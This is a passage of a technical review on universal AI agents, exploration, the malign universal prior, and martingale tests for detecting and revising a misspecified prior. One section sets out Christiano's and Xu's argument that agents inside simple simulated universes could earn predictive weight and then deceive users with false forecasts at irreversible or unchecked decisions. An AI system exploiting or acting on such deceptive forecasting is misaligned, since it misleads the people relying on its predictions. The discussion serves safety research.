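AIXI can decide to stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable. In their example, an agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or pull a lever. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the lever will always pay 0. Otherwise, the lever pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent discounts rewards by 10 per cent per step. Pulling the lever once at the start raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it pulls at step 100 and gets nothing, another pull has an expected value of at most 0.455, so it never tries again. It will miss out if the lever starts paying at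 step 101, but its decision was sensible given what it knew.

They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor if its models include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The dogmatic robot would give up its belief if a mentor used the chute, but not if the mentor always took the stairs.

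### Universal agents since 2025

Recent work on universal agents has mostly tried to make the prior include the true environment when that environment contains the agent itself or others like it. The main tool is a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours a version of AIXI whose models can use such an oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than its models, so the models can include environments containing agents like it, though the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

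In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) start from a prior over whole universes that include the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. They use reflective oracles to give the prior a grain of truth. They prove that such agents settle into an equilibrium in which each does approximately what is best according to its own beliefs, as the robot on the stairs already does. They acknowledge the danger of dogmatic priors and point to Thompson sampling as a remedy.

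Kim and Lee's model-free agent also needs a grain of truth, and it explores by taking random actions at a fixed rate. For any margin the designer chooses, suitable settings ensure that the agent eventually comes within that margin of the best available value. With a margin of 0.1 and rewards that lose 1 per cent of their value per step, the theorem allows at most one random action in 10,000. Kim and Lee add the same kind of exploration to Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts its own behaviour, because the original proof of its optimality relied on unjustified assumptions.

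A prior can contain a grain of truth and still be dogmatic, so an agent has to explore to correct a false belief that an action is dangerous. Kim and Lee's agent never stops acting at random, so it will eventually take every short sequence of actions that it keeps having the chance to take. In a world with traps, some of those sequences may be fatal.

### The malign universal prior

A prior is dogmatic only if its designer chooses an odd language. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that an ordinary universal prior may also mislead its users, because much of its weight may lie on models that contain agents with their own aims.

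Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains how this could happen. The universal prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a short program that computes an entire universe can have considerable weight. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe in which intelligent life evolves and a rule for reading a string of digits from it.

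The inhabitants might work out that their universe is simple and that people elsewhere base important decisions on a universal prior. If they controlled the part of their world that supplies the digits, they could influence those decisions. They would first need to gain weight by predicting well, perhaps by simulating the user's world. Then they would change the forecast when it affected a decision they cared about.

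Their program competes with a direct model of the user's world, which must specify that universe and then use many more bits to pick out the one camera whose images the user wants to predict. The inhabitants' program can leave out some of those bits, because the inhabitants are interested only in places where somebody is using the prior for an important decision. Xu estimates that describing such a situation takes at least a megabyte, so another thousand bytes to describe the inhabitants' own universe would add little.

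Suppose the inhabitants' program is ten bits shorter than the direct model. It then starts with about a thousand times the weight, and keeps that lead as long as both predict equally well. As with the dogmatic prior, checking past forecasts would reveal nothing wrong. But a false forecast about something the user later observes is evidence against the inhabitants' program. The direct model limits the mixture's extra loss to about ten bits, which is the loss from one forecast that gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand. The inhabitants could therefore deceive the user only rarely, though once might be enough if the decision were irreversible. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* adds that they could also make false forecasts about actions the user is unlikely to choose. Nobody would check those forecasts, so this deception could last as long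 as the robot's fear of the chute.

### Replies to Christiano's argument

Some critics object that a program that predicts well and then deceives must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu answers that the program need not contain the plan to deceive, because the inhabitants of the universe it simulates work out the plan. Other critics expect the influence of civilisations with different aims to cancel out. Xu replies that the prior's weight on a program falls exponentially with the program's length, so the simplest universe with such a civilisation may have most of the influence.

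A more serious difficulty is that the inhabitants cannot see which features of their world the program prints, so they would have to guess among an enormous number of possible rules. Defenders of the argument answer that the inhabitants could send the same message through many of the simplest channels. A program that happens to print the images from one particular camera on Earth also needs an improbable rule.

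In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the inhabitants could understand the prior well enough to control it without the computing power needed to run it. One reply in the same discussion is that most problems have both slow and fast algorithms, so the inhabitants could use a faster one than the prior does.

Wyeth (2025) was sceptical of the argument but came to take it more seriously. The universal prior treats the predictor as outside the world, so it does not favour data from a robot's camera over data from the inside of a star. Yet anyone who builds a predictor knows that it is a machine in the world it predicts. Because the inhabitants are interested in decision-makers, their program partly makes up for this omission, which gives it an advantage it arguably should not have.

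Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice, because the other universe has to meet so many conditions. It must be simple, produce intelligent life without extra instructions, and do so early enough that the program can specify when to look in only a few bits. Its inhabitants need vast computing power and a strong wish to influence universes they can never visit. Each important decision that passes without interference is also evidence against such inhabitants, though this evidence accumulates slowly. Nobody has calculated the program lengths that would show whether the prior is malign, so the failure Christiano identified remains only a possibility, unlike the one Leike and Hutter proved.

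A real predictor would have to limit the length and running time of the programs it considers. A modified error bound would still hold, because the predictor would do nearly as well as any program within those limits. But the limit on running time would probably exclude a full simulation of our universe, and therefore the direct model that was supposed to expose the false forecasts. The predictor would have to rely on approximations that take less computation, and the bound on its total error would still allow a few mistakes at the worst possible moments.

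## Can an agent tell from its own predictions that its prior is wrong?

An agent with a dogmatic or malign prior can have a perfect forecasting record. If the prior merely omits the truth, the agent's forecasts will usually be poor, and the agent can test the prior by checking its forecasting record, which it could not do from the posterior alone.

### A confident posterior over bad models

Suppose an agent is watching someone toss a coin. Its prior allows only three chances of heads, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and gives them equal weight. The coin then lands heads twenty times in a row, as a two-headed coin would. Each head multiplies the weight of 0.6 by 1.2 relative to 0.5 and by 1.5 relative to 0.4, so the agent ends up 97 per cent sure that the chance of heads is 0.6. It gives the next toss a 0.597 chance of landing heads.

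Like the robot with no blocked-chute model, the agent has settled on the least bad of its models. Kruschke (2013) notes in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* that this need not be a good one. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) add in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that the agent can't foresee the problem, because even when its prior excludes the truth, it gives zero probability to all the data on which its posterior would fail to find the truth. Our agent, for example, is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6.

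To repair this, we could add a hypothesis called "none of the above", with a weight of, say, 1 per cent, but to apply Bayes' rule we would have to make up the probability of twenty heads under that hypothesis. Its posterior weight is 97 per cent if we take it to mean that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, but 0.08 per cent if we take it to mean that every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely. Gelman and Shalizi make the general point that adding a catch-all hypothesis can change the posterior substantially.

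The agent also can't detect a wrong prior just by looking for data to which it assigned a low probability. Its mixture gave twenty heads a probability of one in 80,000, but it gives any particular sequence of ten heads and ten tails a probability of only one in 1.35 million. Every long sequence is improbable, so the agent needs something to compare its forecasts with.

### Betting against the mixture

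Let P be the agent's mixture and Q a broader predictor. For the coin, Q can be the mixture that spreads its weight evenly over every bias from 0 to 1, which gives n heads in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1). The test uses the ratio

M = Q(data so far) / P(data so far)

| Heads in a row | P | Q | Ratio M | Posterior weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.167 | 4.2 | 65% |
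| 10 | 0.0024 | 0.091 | 38 | 85% |
| 13 | 0.00048 | 0.071 | 149 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.0000125 | 0.048 | 3,807 | 97% |

The ratio passes 100 at the 13th head. The agent becomes steadily more confident in 0.6 while the evidence against its whole set of models grows.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, interpret such a ratio as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one unit and bets all the money on each toss, dividing it between heads and tails according to Q, at odds set by P. After the first head, the gambler still has one unit. The chance of another head is now 0.513 under P and 0.667 under Q. Another head would multiply the money by 0.667/0.513, or 1.299, and a tail would multiply it by 0.685. If P is right, the expected multiplier is 0.513 × 1.299 + 0.487 × 0.685 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain.

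A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The ratio Q/P is a martingale if P is right, because multiplying each possible value of Q/P by its probability under P leaves Q's probabilities, which add to 1. The ratio also starts at 1 and is never negative, so it is a test martingale.

In 1939 Jean Ville proved that, if P is right, the chance that a test martingale ever reaches 1/a is at most a. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the money reaches 1/a. No stopping rule makes fair bets favourable, so the expected final amount is at most 1. If the gambler reaches 1/a with probability p, the expected final amount is at least p/a, so p cannot exceed a. For example, the chance of ever doubling your money in a sequence of fair bets is at most one half, as *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) notes. An agent that raises the alarm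 when the ratio reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, however long it keeps watching.

An ordinary significance test limits the rate of false alarms only if the sample size is chosen in advance. Someone who keeps checking until the result is significant will get false alarms far too often. Ramdas and colleagues mention a survey in which 56 per cent of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. An agent that monitors itself checks after every observation, so it needs a limit on false alarms that holds however many times it checks.

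### What the guarantee covers

The 1 per cent limit applies if the data come from the mixture, as they would if someone had picked the coin's bias at random using the agent's own weights. For a coin whose bias is exactly 0.6, the limit is 3 per cent, because P gives each event at least a third of the probability that the 0.6 model gives it. In general, a limit of a becomes a/w if the true model has prior weight w. If w is one in a billion, this offers no protection, and the agent may well reject a prior that includes the truth. That alarm could still be useful, since a prior can also be misspecified by giving the truth too little weight.

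The agent can protect all its models equally by computing a separate ratio against each one and waiting until the smallest reaches 100. Ramdas and colleagues call such a running minimum an e-process. In the coin example, the smallest ratio is the one against 0.6, which reaches 133 at the 15th head, so the extra protection requires two more tosses.

The false alarm rate is usually below Ville's limit because the ratio tends to jump past the threshold instead of landing on it. At the 13th head, for example, it goes from 95 to 149. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), a test with a nominal limit of 5 per cent might falsely reject only 3.2 per cent of the time. An agent that knows when it will stop watching can sometimes use a lower threshold to get an earlier alarm, but it may lose the guarantee if it continues past that point.

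The false-alarm limit depends only on P, so Q doesn't have to be true. The agent can use the test even if neither predictor includes the real coin. An alarm means that either P is wrong or something happened that was very unlikely under P.

The ratio is also a Bayes factor. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) reviews the connection. If the agent had given Q a prior weight of 1 per cent, a ratio of 3,807 would have raised it to 97 per cent. The "none of the above" example used the same calculation, with a catch-all that treated every bias as equally likely. With the test, the agent can use Q without first choosing a prior weight for it.

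### Choosing the rival predictor

The agent could have raised the alarm sooner by betting on "every toss is heads", which would have pushed the ratio past 100 at the eighth head. But a single tail would reduce the ratio to zero, and no later evidence could raise it again. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". If the agent instead split its starting money evenly between "every toss is heads" and the uniform mixture, the ratio would pass 100 at the ninth head, and a tail would not reduce it to zero.

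The gambler must place each bet before seeing the outcome. Q's predictions can depend on past tosses, as the uniform mixture's do, but the agent can't choose "every toss is heads" as its Q after seeing eight heads and then count those eight heads as evidence.

Suppose a different coin alternates between heads and tails forever. The uniform mixture Q ignores the order of the tosses, so it does no better than P. The ratio is 0.35 after twenty tosses and 0.12 after a thousand, so the agent never raises the alarm, even though every toss is easy to predict.

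The most general Q would be a universal predictor, which mixes all computable forecasting rules. If the rule "alternate heads and tails" takes 30 bits to write down, a universal Q gives the alternating sequence a probability of at least 2⁻³⁰. P gives it roughly 2⁻ⁿ after n tosses, so the ratio Q/P passes 100 by the 37th toss. The same argument works for any pattern that a program can describe. If the ratio of some computable forecaster's probability to P's grows without limit, Q/P will eventually pass any threshold, even if that forecaster isn't exactly right.

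No program can compute this Q, because none can determine what every other program will eventually predict. An agent could run the programs it has time for and add up their contributions. This underestimates Q, so it can delay an alarm but adds no false ones. However, the agent won't know how large the underestimate is, and a low ratio doesn't prove that no pattern exists.

The test is less useful to an agent that already has a universal prior. The agent's P never falls more than about 30 bits behind any forecaster that takes 30 bits to describe, so the ratio can't keep growing. A dogmatic prior passes the test for the same reason.

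### Testing a model of another agent

The uncertain part of an agent's world may be another agent. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes a method, first presented in 2015, for testing a model of another agent's behaviour while interacting with it. The method needs no alternative Q, only a single hypothesis that gives a probability for each action the other agent might take next. The agent tests whether the other's actions look as if they came from that hypothesis.

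At each step, the agent records the other agent's real action and draws an imaginary one from its hypothesis about that agent's behavior. This produces a real and an imaginary sequence of actions. A score function measures how well a sequence fits the hypothesis. The test statistic is the difference between the two sequences' scores, averaged over the interaction so far.

The agent also has to know how large a difference chance alone would produce. It draws more imaginary sequences, typically 50, and calculates the statistic for each. It then fits a bell curve that can lean to one side, because the distribution is often lopsided early on. It divides the curve's height at the real statistic by its height at the peak, treats the result as an approximate p-value, and rejects the hypothesis if this is below 0.01.

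Albrecht and Ramamoorthy combined up to three score functions. The first compares the probability of the other agent's chosen action under the hypothesis with that of the most likely action. The second compares the chosen action's probability with that of an action drawn at random from the hypothesis. The third compares how often the other agent has used each action with how often the hypothesis predicted it would.

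They first simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, in which the other agent followed a random series of probabilities over 2, 10 or 20 actions. The hypothesis was correct in half of the interactions. Accuracy, the share of steps with the right verdict, was often close to 100 per cent. The frequency score alone failed badly, because all these random behaviours use each action about equally often in the long run. The uniform mixture misses the alternating coin for a similar reason. Adding either of the other scores solved the problem, though one combination needed much more evidence when there were many actions. Even with ten imaginary sequences, accuracy averaged 90 per cent.

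The next experiments used 78 simple games and three kinds of agent that adapt to their opponent. The test still usually accepted correct hypotheses, but it did not reliably reject wrong ones. Some of the opponents were decision trees, in which each branch depends on what the testing agent did earlier. If the hypothesis is wrong only about branches that the testing agent's actions never reach, the data contain no sign of the error.

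Accuracy improved significantly when the testing agent acted at random, especially against decision trees. It stayed fairly low against neural networks, partly because some of the networks behaved almost identically. Random actions can also lead an agent into a trap, so they are not a safe general remedy.

Accuracy per step also differs from Ville's guarantee, which limits the chance of ever rejecting a correct hypothesis. A test that is right at 99 per cent of 10,000 steps is still wrong at 100 of them, so an agent that abandoned its hypothesis at the first rejection could easily abandon a correct one. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that an agent should react to persistent rejection and combine the p-value with other evidence.

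### Learners that can reject their own assumptions

A learning algorithm can have this kind of check built in. In the standard theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, a learner sees labelled examples and must find a rule that labels new ones. Its answer is guaranteed to be nearly accurate with probability at least 1 − δ, but only if the true rule is in the class the learner considers.

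*Evaluating Bias During Pac-Learning* (Chrisman, 1989) showed how to convert any reasonable learner of this kind into one that either returns an accurate rule or reports that its assumption is bad. The conversion tests whether the learner performs as guaranteed. The output is reliable with probability 1 − δ, whether or not the assumption holds.

Suppose a learner guarantees an error rate of at most 0.01 per cent when its assumption is correct. We test its rule on 90 fresh examples and accept it only if it gets all of them right. A rule that meets the guarantee fails this test less than 1 per cent of the time, and a rule that is wrong on more than 5 per cent of cases passes less than 1 per cent of the time. The test doesn't assume realizability, but it does assume that the fresh examples come from the same source as the cases the learner will meet later, which may not hold for an agent whose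 actions change what it sees next.

The idea returned in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022), which pairs a learner with a tester. The tester must usually accept when the assumption about the data holds, and whenever it has a reasonable chance of accepting, the learner must do nearly as well as the best rule in its class. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) recommend the approach for algorithms in general in *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*. In their version, an algorithm either gives a correct answer or throws a "Tantrum", which it may not do if its assumptions hold.

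They worked out how many queries this takes for one task, deciding whether a flat boundary could separate two kinds of points in n dimensions. A tester that assumes the points follow a standard bell-shaped distribution needs only a fixed number of queries, however large n is, while one that assumes nothing needs roughly n. Chen and colleagues' tester needs at most about n^(2/3), which for a million dimensions is about 10,000 queries instead of about a million, ignoring constant factors. Those factors are enormous, because the bound also grows with the 38th power of the required precision. Still, the result shows that an algorithm only has to check the features of its assumption that affect its answer, not the whole assumption, which no finite sample could verify in this case.

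Checking can also be much harder than learning. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient learning method that certifies its answer as long as the chance of a wrong label stays clearly below one half. If every label is a fair coin toss, all rules are equally good and an ordinary learner can return any of them, but a learner that must certify its answer has to show that no rule in its class does better. The paper proves that this takes more than polynomial time if a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as people believe, because labels with a hidden pattern can look just like coin tosses. An agent that predicts badly may therefore have no practical way to tell whether its world is random or its models are missing a pattern.

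### Predictive checks

Statisticians usually test a Bayesian model with a posterior predictive check. They fit the model, use it to simulate new data sets of the same size, and see whether the real data look unusual in comparison. If they compare the number of heads, the agent's model fails the check, because its posterior gives twenty heads in twenty new tosses a probability of one in 28,000. In 1980 George Box proposed simulating from the prior instead, which gives a probability of one in 80,000. The posterior check is milder because the agent has already used the twenty heads to move its weight towards 0.6. Statisticians disagree about whether this double use of the data makes posterior checks too weak.

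A check can find only the kind of misfit it measures. Counting heads would not reveal a problem with the alternating coin, but counting switches between heads and tails would, because the posterior gives perfect alternation a probability of about one in 650,000.

Gelman and Shalizi give an example of such checks from a study of how income affects voting in American states. Their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. When they graphed the data against the fitted model, they saw that this assumption was wrong, so they let the effect vary by state. They did this without ever calculating the probability that any of their models was true. With the new model, they found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

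They call this "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models". In their view, software that applies Bayes' rule can't check whether the model it was given is wrong, so the scientist has to do that from outside. A check lets the scientist reject a model without having a replacement, much as physicists knew that Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity.

Kruschke agrees that the checks are important but thinks they should end in ordinary Bayesian inference. He generated data from a curve with a few outliers and fitted a straight line. The misfit was obvious to the eye, but when he defined a measure of curvature, it gave a p-value of 0.116, too high to reject the line. When he fitted a model that allowed a curve, the posterior clearly favoured one. He then searched the residuals of this correct model for something odd, invented a measure of "torsion" to match, and got a p-value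 of 0.032, low enough by the usual standard to reject the model that had produced the data. Kruschke concludes that an analyst who notices a misfit should write down a larger model that could explain it and use Bayes' rule to assess that model.

In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) concede that Kruschke may be right that the comparison itself could be Bayesian. They also ask how an artificial intelligence would carry out these checks. It could do the inference and perhaps expand its models from a stock of parts, but it would seem to need a little person inside to look at the graphs and notice what is wrong.

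A likelihood-ratio test avoids that difficulty, because the agent can calculate Q/P without judging what looks odd. It also prevents the mistake in Kruschke's torsion example, since the gambler has to bet before seeing the outcome. But someone still has to choose Q by deciding which patterns are worth betting on, and a person looking at a graph may notice a pattern that nobody included.

### False alarms and delay

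A stricter threshold makes false alarms less likely but delays real ones. If the agent waits for a ratio of 10,000 instead of 100, the upper limit on the chance of a false alarm falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and the alarm comes at the 23rd head instead of the 13th.

The delay is much longer when the truth is close to one of the agent's models. The ratio takes about 290 tosses to reach 100 if 70 per cent of the tosses come up heads, and about 1,500 if 55 per cent do. A warehouse robot with no model of a blocked chute would raise the alarm only at the 62nd broken parcel in a row, because its damaged-chute model already predicts each breakage with probability 0.9. Small forecast errors often do little harm, so a slow alarm may be acceptable. But a model that is nearly right about the average toss can still be badly wrong about a rare event that matters more.

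A long normal history can also delay the alarm after a change. Suppose the coin gives 500 heads and 500 tails in no particular order, then lands only heads. The uniform Q has been updated on the same thousand tosses as P, so it also adjusts slowly, and the ratio does not reach 100 until about 420 heads later. If the agent had reset Q and the ratio every hundred tosses, while keeping its own posterior, it would have raised the alarm at the 11th head. But each reset allows another 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, so the agent could expect up to one false alarm over 10,000 tosses.

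Even a quick alarm comes only after some bad forecasts. By the fifth toss, the ratio is at most about 4, which is far too low to justify rejecting P, so the alarm would come too late to prevent an irreversible bet on that toss. After the alarm, the agent still has to decide what to believe, and a Q good enough to show that P predicts badly may not be good enough to replace it.

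## What should an agent believe once its prior has failed?

An agent whose mixture has failed the ratio test needs new beliefs, and Bayes' rule alone may not provide them. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several solutions, most of which keep Bayes' rule for ordinary evidence and add a second rule for evidence that discredits the prior or reveals a possibility it left out.

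### Switching to another prior

Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes an agent that has several priors in mind but uses only one at a time. Each prior has a second-order weight, which measures how plausible the agent finds that prior as a whole. The procedure, called the Hypothesis Testing model, has three steps:

1. Before any news arrives, the agent adopts the prior with the largest second-order weight.
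2. When news arrives, the agent looks up the probability that this prior gave it. If the probability is above a fixed threshold, the agent applies Bayes' rule to the prior and carries on.
3. Otherwise, the agent multiplies each prior's second-order weight by the probability that prior gave to the news. It adopts the prior with the largest product and applies Bayes' rule to that one.

Suppose an agent that manages investments has two priors and a threshold of 0.01. Prior A gives a market crash this year a probability of 0.001, and prior B gives it 0.3. Then the market crashes.

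| Prior | Second-order weight | Probability of a crash | Product | Updated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The agent was using A, which gave the crash a probability below the threshold, so it switches to B.

An ordinary Bayesian agent would have averaged the two priors from the start. After the crash it would put 97 per cent on B, so its beliefs would end up similar to the switching agent's. The two differed much more before the crash, when the averaging agent gave it a probability of 0.031 and the switching agent, using A alone, gave it 0.001. If insurance costs 1 unit and a crash costs an uninsured agent 100, the averaging agent expects to lose about 3 units without insurance, so it buys it. The switching agent expects to lose only 0.1, so it doesn't buy insurance, and it adopts the better prior only after it has taken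 the loss.

Switching can also discard too much. If A had given the crash a probability of 0.009 and B had given it 0.1, the averaging agent would be only 55 per cent sure of B afterwards, while the switching agent would go from relying entirely on A to relying entirely on B.

In return, the agent has to work out the forecasts of only one prior at a time. Ortoleva suggests that this is sensible when models take a lot of work to estimate, and cites work by Gilboa and Samuelson in which people who consider complex theories overfit their data and predict worse. The rule also covers news that the agent's current prior gave zero probability, as long as another prior gave it a positive probability. But an agent that included the other prior in its average could handle that news too, so an agent that has the resources to average has little reason to switch.

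### The price of leaving Bayes' rule

There is a classic objection to any departure from Bayes' rule. Someone who knows how the agent will react can offer it a set of bets, each of which it considers fair, that together guarantee it a loss. Such a set is called a Dutch book. Suppose A and B also disagree about what follows a crash, with A giving a recovery within a year a probability of 0.8 and B giving it 0.2. A bookmaker could then proceed as follows:

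- Before the news, the agent buys a ticket for $80 that pays $100 if the market crashes and then recovers. The bookmaker will refund the price if there is no crash.
- The agent also bets 6 cents on a crash at odds of 999 to 1.
- If the market crashes, the agent switches to B and sells the ticket back for $20.

Without a crash, the agent gets its refund and loses the 6 cents. With a crash, it loses $60 on the ticket and wins $59.94 on the side bet, so it again loses 6 cents.

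*A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein 2010) shows that a Dutch book exists against any agent that gives every sequence of observations a nonzero probability and departs from Bayes' rule. But the guaranteed loss is small if switches are rare. It is at most the agent's initial probability of ever switching, multiplied by the most it can win or lose on bets it makes after a switch. If a crash is the only news that would make our agent switch, the limit is 0.001 × $80, or 8 cents. For an agent with a 5 per cent chance of switching and a limit of $100 on its later bets, it is $5.

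The proof uses the agent's original beliefs to value all the bets. By those beliefs, every bet the agent accepts before a switch has an expected value of at least zero. The agent makes the later bets only if it switches, so their expected loss is at most the probability of a switch times the largest possible loss. A guaranteed loss cannot be larger than the expected loss, so the same limit applies to it.

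This result holds even if none of the agent's priors is true, but it limits only the losses from inconsistency, and a consistent agent can lose far more by being wrong. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) also questions whether the objection applies. A rational agent may refuse to bet for or against an event because it worries about what it could lose if something unforeseen happened, and nobody can build a Dutch book from bets the agent refuses.

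Weinstein's limit is useful only if the total chance of switching is small, which Ortoleva's threshold does not ensure. If an agent believes a coin is fair, it gives every sequence of seven tosses a probability of 1 in 128, which is below a threshold of 0.01. It is therefore certain to reject its prior if it treats the seven tosses as one piece of news. If it judges each toss separately, it never rejects its prior, even after a thousand heads, because each result had a probability of one half. The ratio test avoids both problems. Under the agent's mixture, the ratio has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. If the agent switches only when that happens and keeps its later bets within $100, no set of bets can guarantee that it loses more than $1.

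Weinstein also explains how an agent can switch in response to patterns it did not think of in advance. When the agent begins to suspect a pattern, it specifies which future observations would make it switch, and checks that they are improbable under its present prior. After six alternating tosses, for example, it might plan to switch if the next seven also alternate, which has a probability of 1 in 128 if the coin is fair. If the probabilities of triggering a switch, added up over all the plans it makes, can never exceed 1 per cent, its total chance of switching under that prior is also at most 1 per cent.

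These precautions control when the agent switches priors, but the second-order weights determine what it believes afterwards. Weinstein points out that Ortoleva's axioms barely restrict those weights, so a designer could choose them to produce almost any reaction to the news.

### Ordered surprises

A simpler rule uses no second-order weights. In *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) describe an agent with a ranked list of beliefs. The agent applies Bayes' rule to the first belief on the list that gives the news a positive probability.

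In one example, an agent has three beliefs about a coin toss. The first allows only heads and tails. The second is that the coin landed on an edge, with probability 7/8 for the normal edge and 1/8 for a worn, thinner one. The third is that the coin landed on one of two marked spots. If the agent learns that the coin landed neither on a face nor on the normal edge, it uses the second belief, because the first ruled this out and the second did not. It concludes that the coin is on its worn edge.

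Ortoleva's rule can give a different answer, even with a threshold of zero. If the three beliefs have second-order weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the product for the edges is 1/3 × 1/8, or 0.04, and the product for the marked spots is 1/6 × 1, or 0.17, so the agent concludes that the coin is on a marked spot. If it had first learned only that the coin was not on a face, it would have chosen the edges. On then learning that the normal edge was also wrong, it would have concluded that the coin was on the worn one. Its conclusion depends on whether it learns the facts together or in two steps. This cannot happen with the ordered surprises rule, which Dominiak and colleagues show is a special case of Ortoleva's rule with a threshold of zero.

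The ranked list helps only when something happens that the agent's current belief gave zero probability. The investing agent would keep prior A after the crash, because prior A gave the crash a probability of 0.001. The warehouse robot would also keep its first belief if its list put its three models of the chute first and the blocked chute second. Those models give a thousand breakages in a row a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁷, which is still above zero, so the robot would never move to the second belief.

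### A reserve for unknown hypotheses

Sometimes the agent has no second prior to turn to and has to add a hypothesis it had not considered. A "none of the above" hypothesis is difficult to use because its posterior weight depends on a made-up forecast, as the twenty-heads example showed. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, keep such a hypothesis in reserve but don't specify its weight or its forecasts. They call this open-minded Bayesianism.

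In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for Salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, for a careless one. If she gave both possibilities equal weight at the start, she now considers a careless kitchen 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one. She can calculate this ratio without knowing anything about the reserve, because the unknown terms cancel.

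But the result was improbable even for a careless kitchen, so she thinks of another explanation, that the test strips were contaminated and would always be positive. She moves this hypothesis out of the reserve, gives it the prior weight she thinks it should have had, and applies Bayes' rule to the five results she already has. Five positive results have a probability of 1 if the strips were contaminated and 0.00032 if the kitchen is careless. With equal prior weights, contamination is therefore 3,125 times more probable. In standard Bayesianism, the new hypothesis would have had zero prior weight, so the old results could not have supported it.

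This works only if the agent keeps its raw data. If the inspector had recorded "five infected dishes" instead of "five positive strips", her record would have contradicted the new explanation.

Leaving the reserve's weight unspecified also answers the philosopher John Earman's worry that later theories would get too little weight to compete. If the reserve had a weight of 1 per cent and each new theory took half of what was left, the tenth would start with about 1 in 100,000. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this because their reserve has no definite weight to use up.

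The drawback is that the agent's probabilities become conditional. The inspector can say how probable a careless kitchen is if one of her listed hypotheses is true, but not how probable it is overall. She would need the overall probability to weigh the harm of closing the restaurant against the harm of leaving it open. She also has to choose a prior weight for an explanation she devised to fit the results. If she considered contaminated strips 10,000 times less probable than a careless kitchen before seeing the results, a careless kitchen would still be about three times more probable after seeing them. Wenmackers and Romeijn do not model how to choose this weight or when to look for a new hypothesis.

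### Keeping the old ratios

When the inspector adds the third hypothesis, the ratio between the first two stays the same. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø made this a general rule for agents that discover a new possibility, and called it reverse Bayesianism. Ordinary updating removes possibilities and rescales the rest, whereas this rule adds one and takes its weight from the others in proportion. In symbols, if s and s′ are two old possibilities, π₀ is the agent's belief before the discovery and π₁ its belief afterwards,

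π₀(s) / π₀(s′) = π₁(s) / π₁(s′)

Suppose the warehouse robot gives weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the chute being sound, worn or damaged, and then adds the possibility that it is blocked, with a weight of 0.4. The old weights become 0.12, 0.30 and 0.18. The rule does not determine the 0.4, or how much weight the robot should reserve for the next discovery. Later versions of the rule, including the one in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), cover agents that expect to discover more.

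*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2019) extends the idea to evidence that the agent could not have described in advance. Suppose a patient is weighing possibilities A, B and C, then learns that C has two forms and that one is ruled out. The patient had not assigned a probability to either form, so Bayes' rule does not apply. Piermont's rule keeps the ratio of A's probability to B's, which the news does not affect, and restricts the new probabilities only as far as Bayesian reasoning requires.

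Even when the ratios between hypotheses stay the same, the conclusions that matter to the agent can change greatly. Before the inspector thought of contaminated strips, she was 99.99997 per cent sure that the kitchen was careless. Afterwards, she puts nearly all her probability on contamination, in which case the strips are no evidence about the kitchen. If she considers careful and careless kitchens equally likely in that case, her probability that the kitchen is careless falls to just over 50 per cent. An agent that applied the rule directly to "careful" and "careless", instead of to its full hypotheses, would stay wrongly confident.

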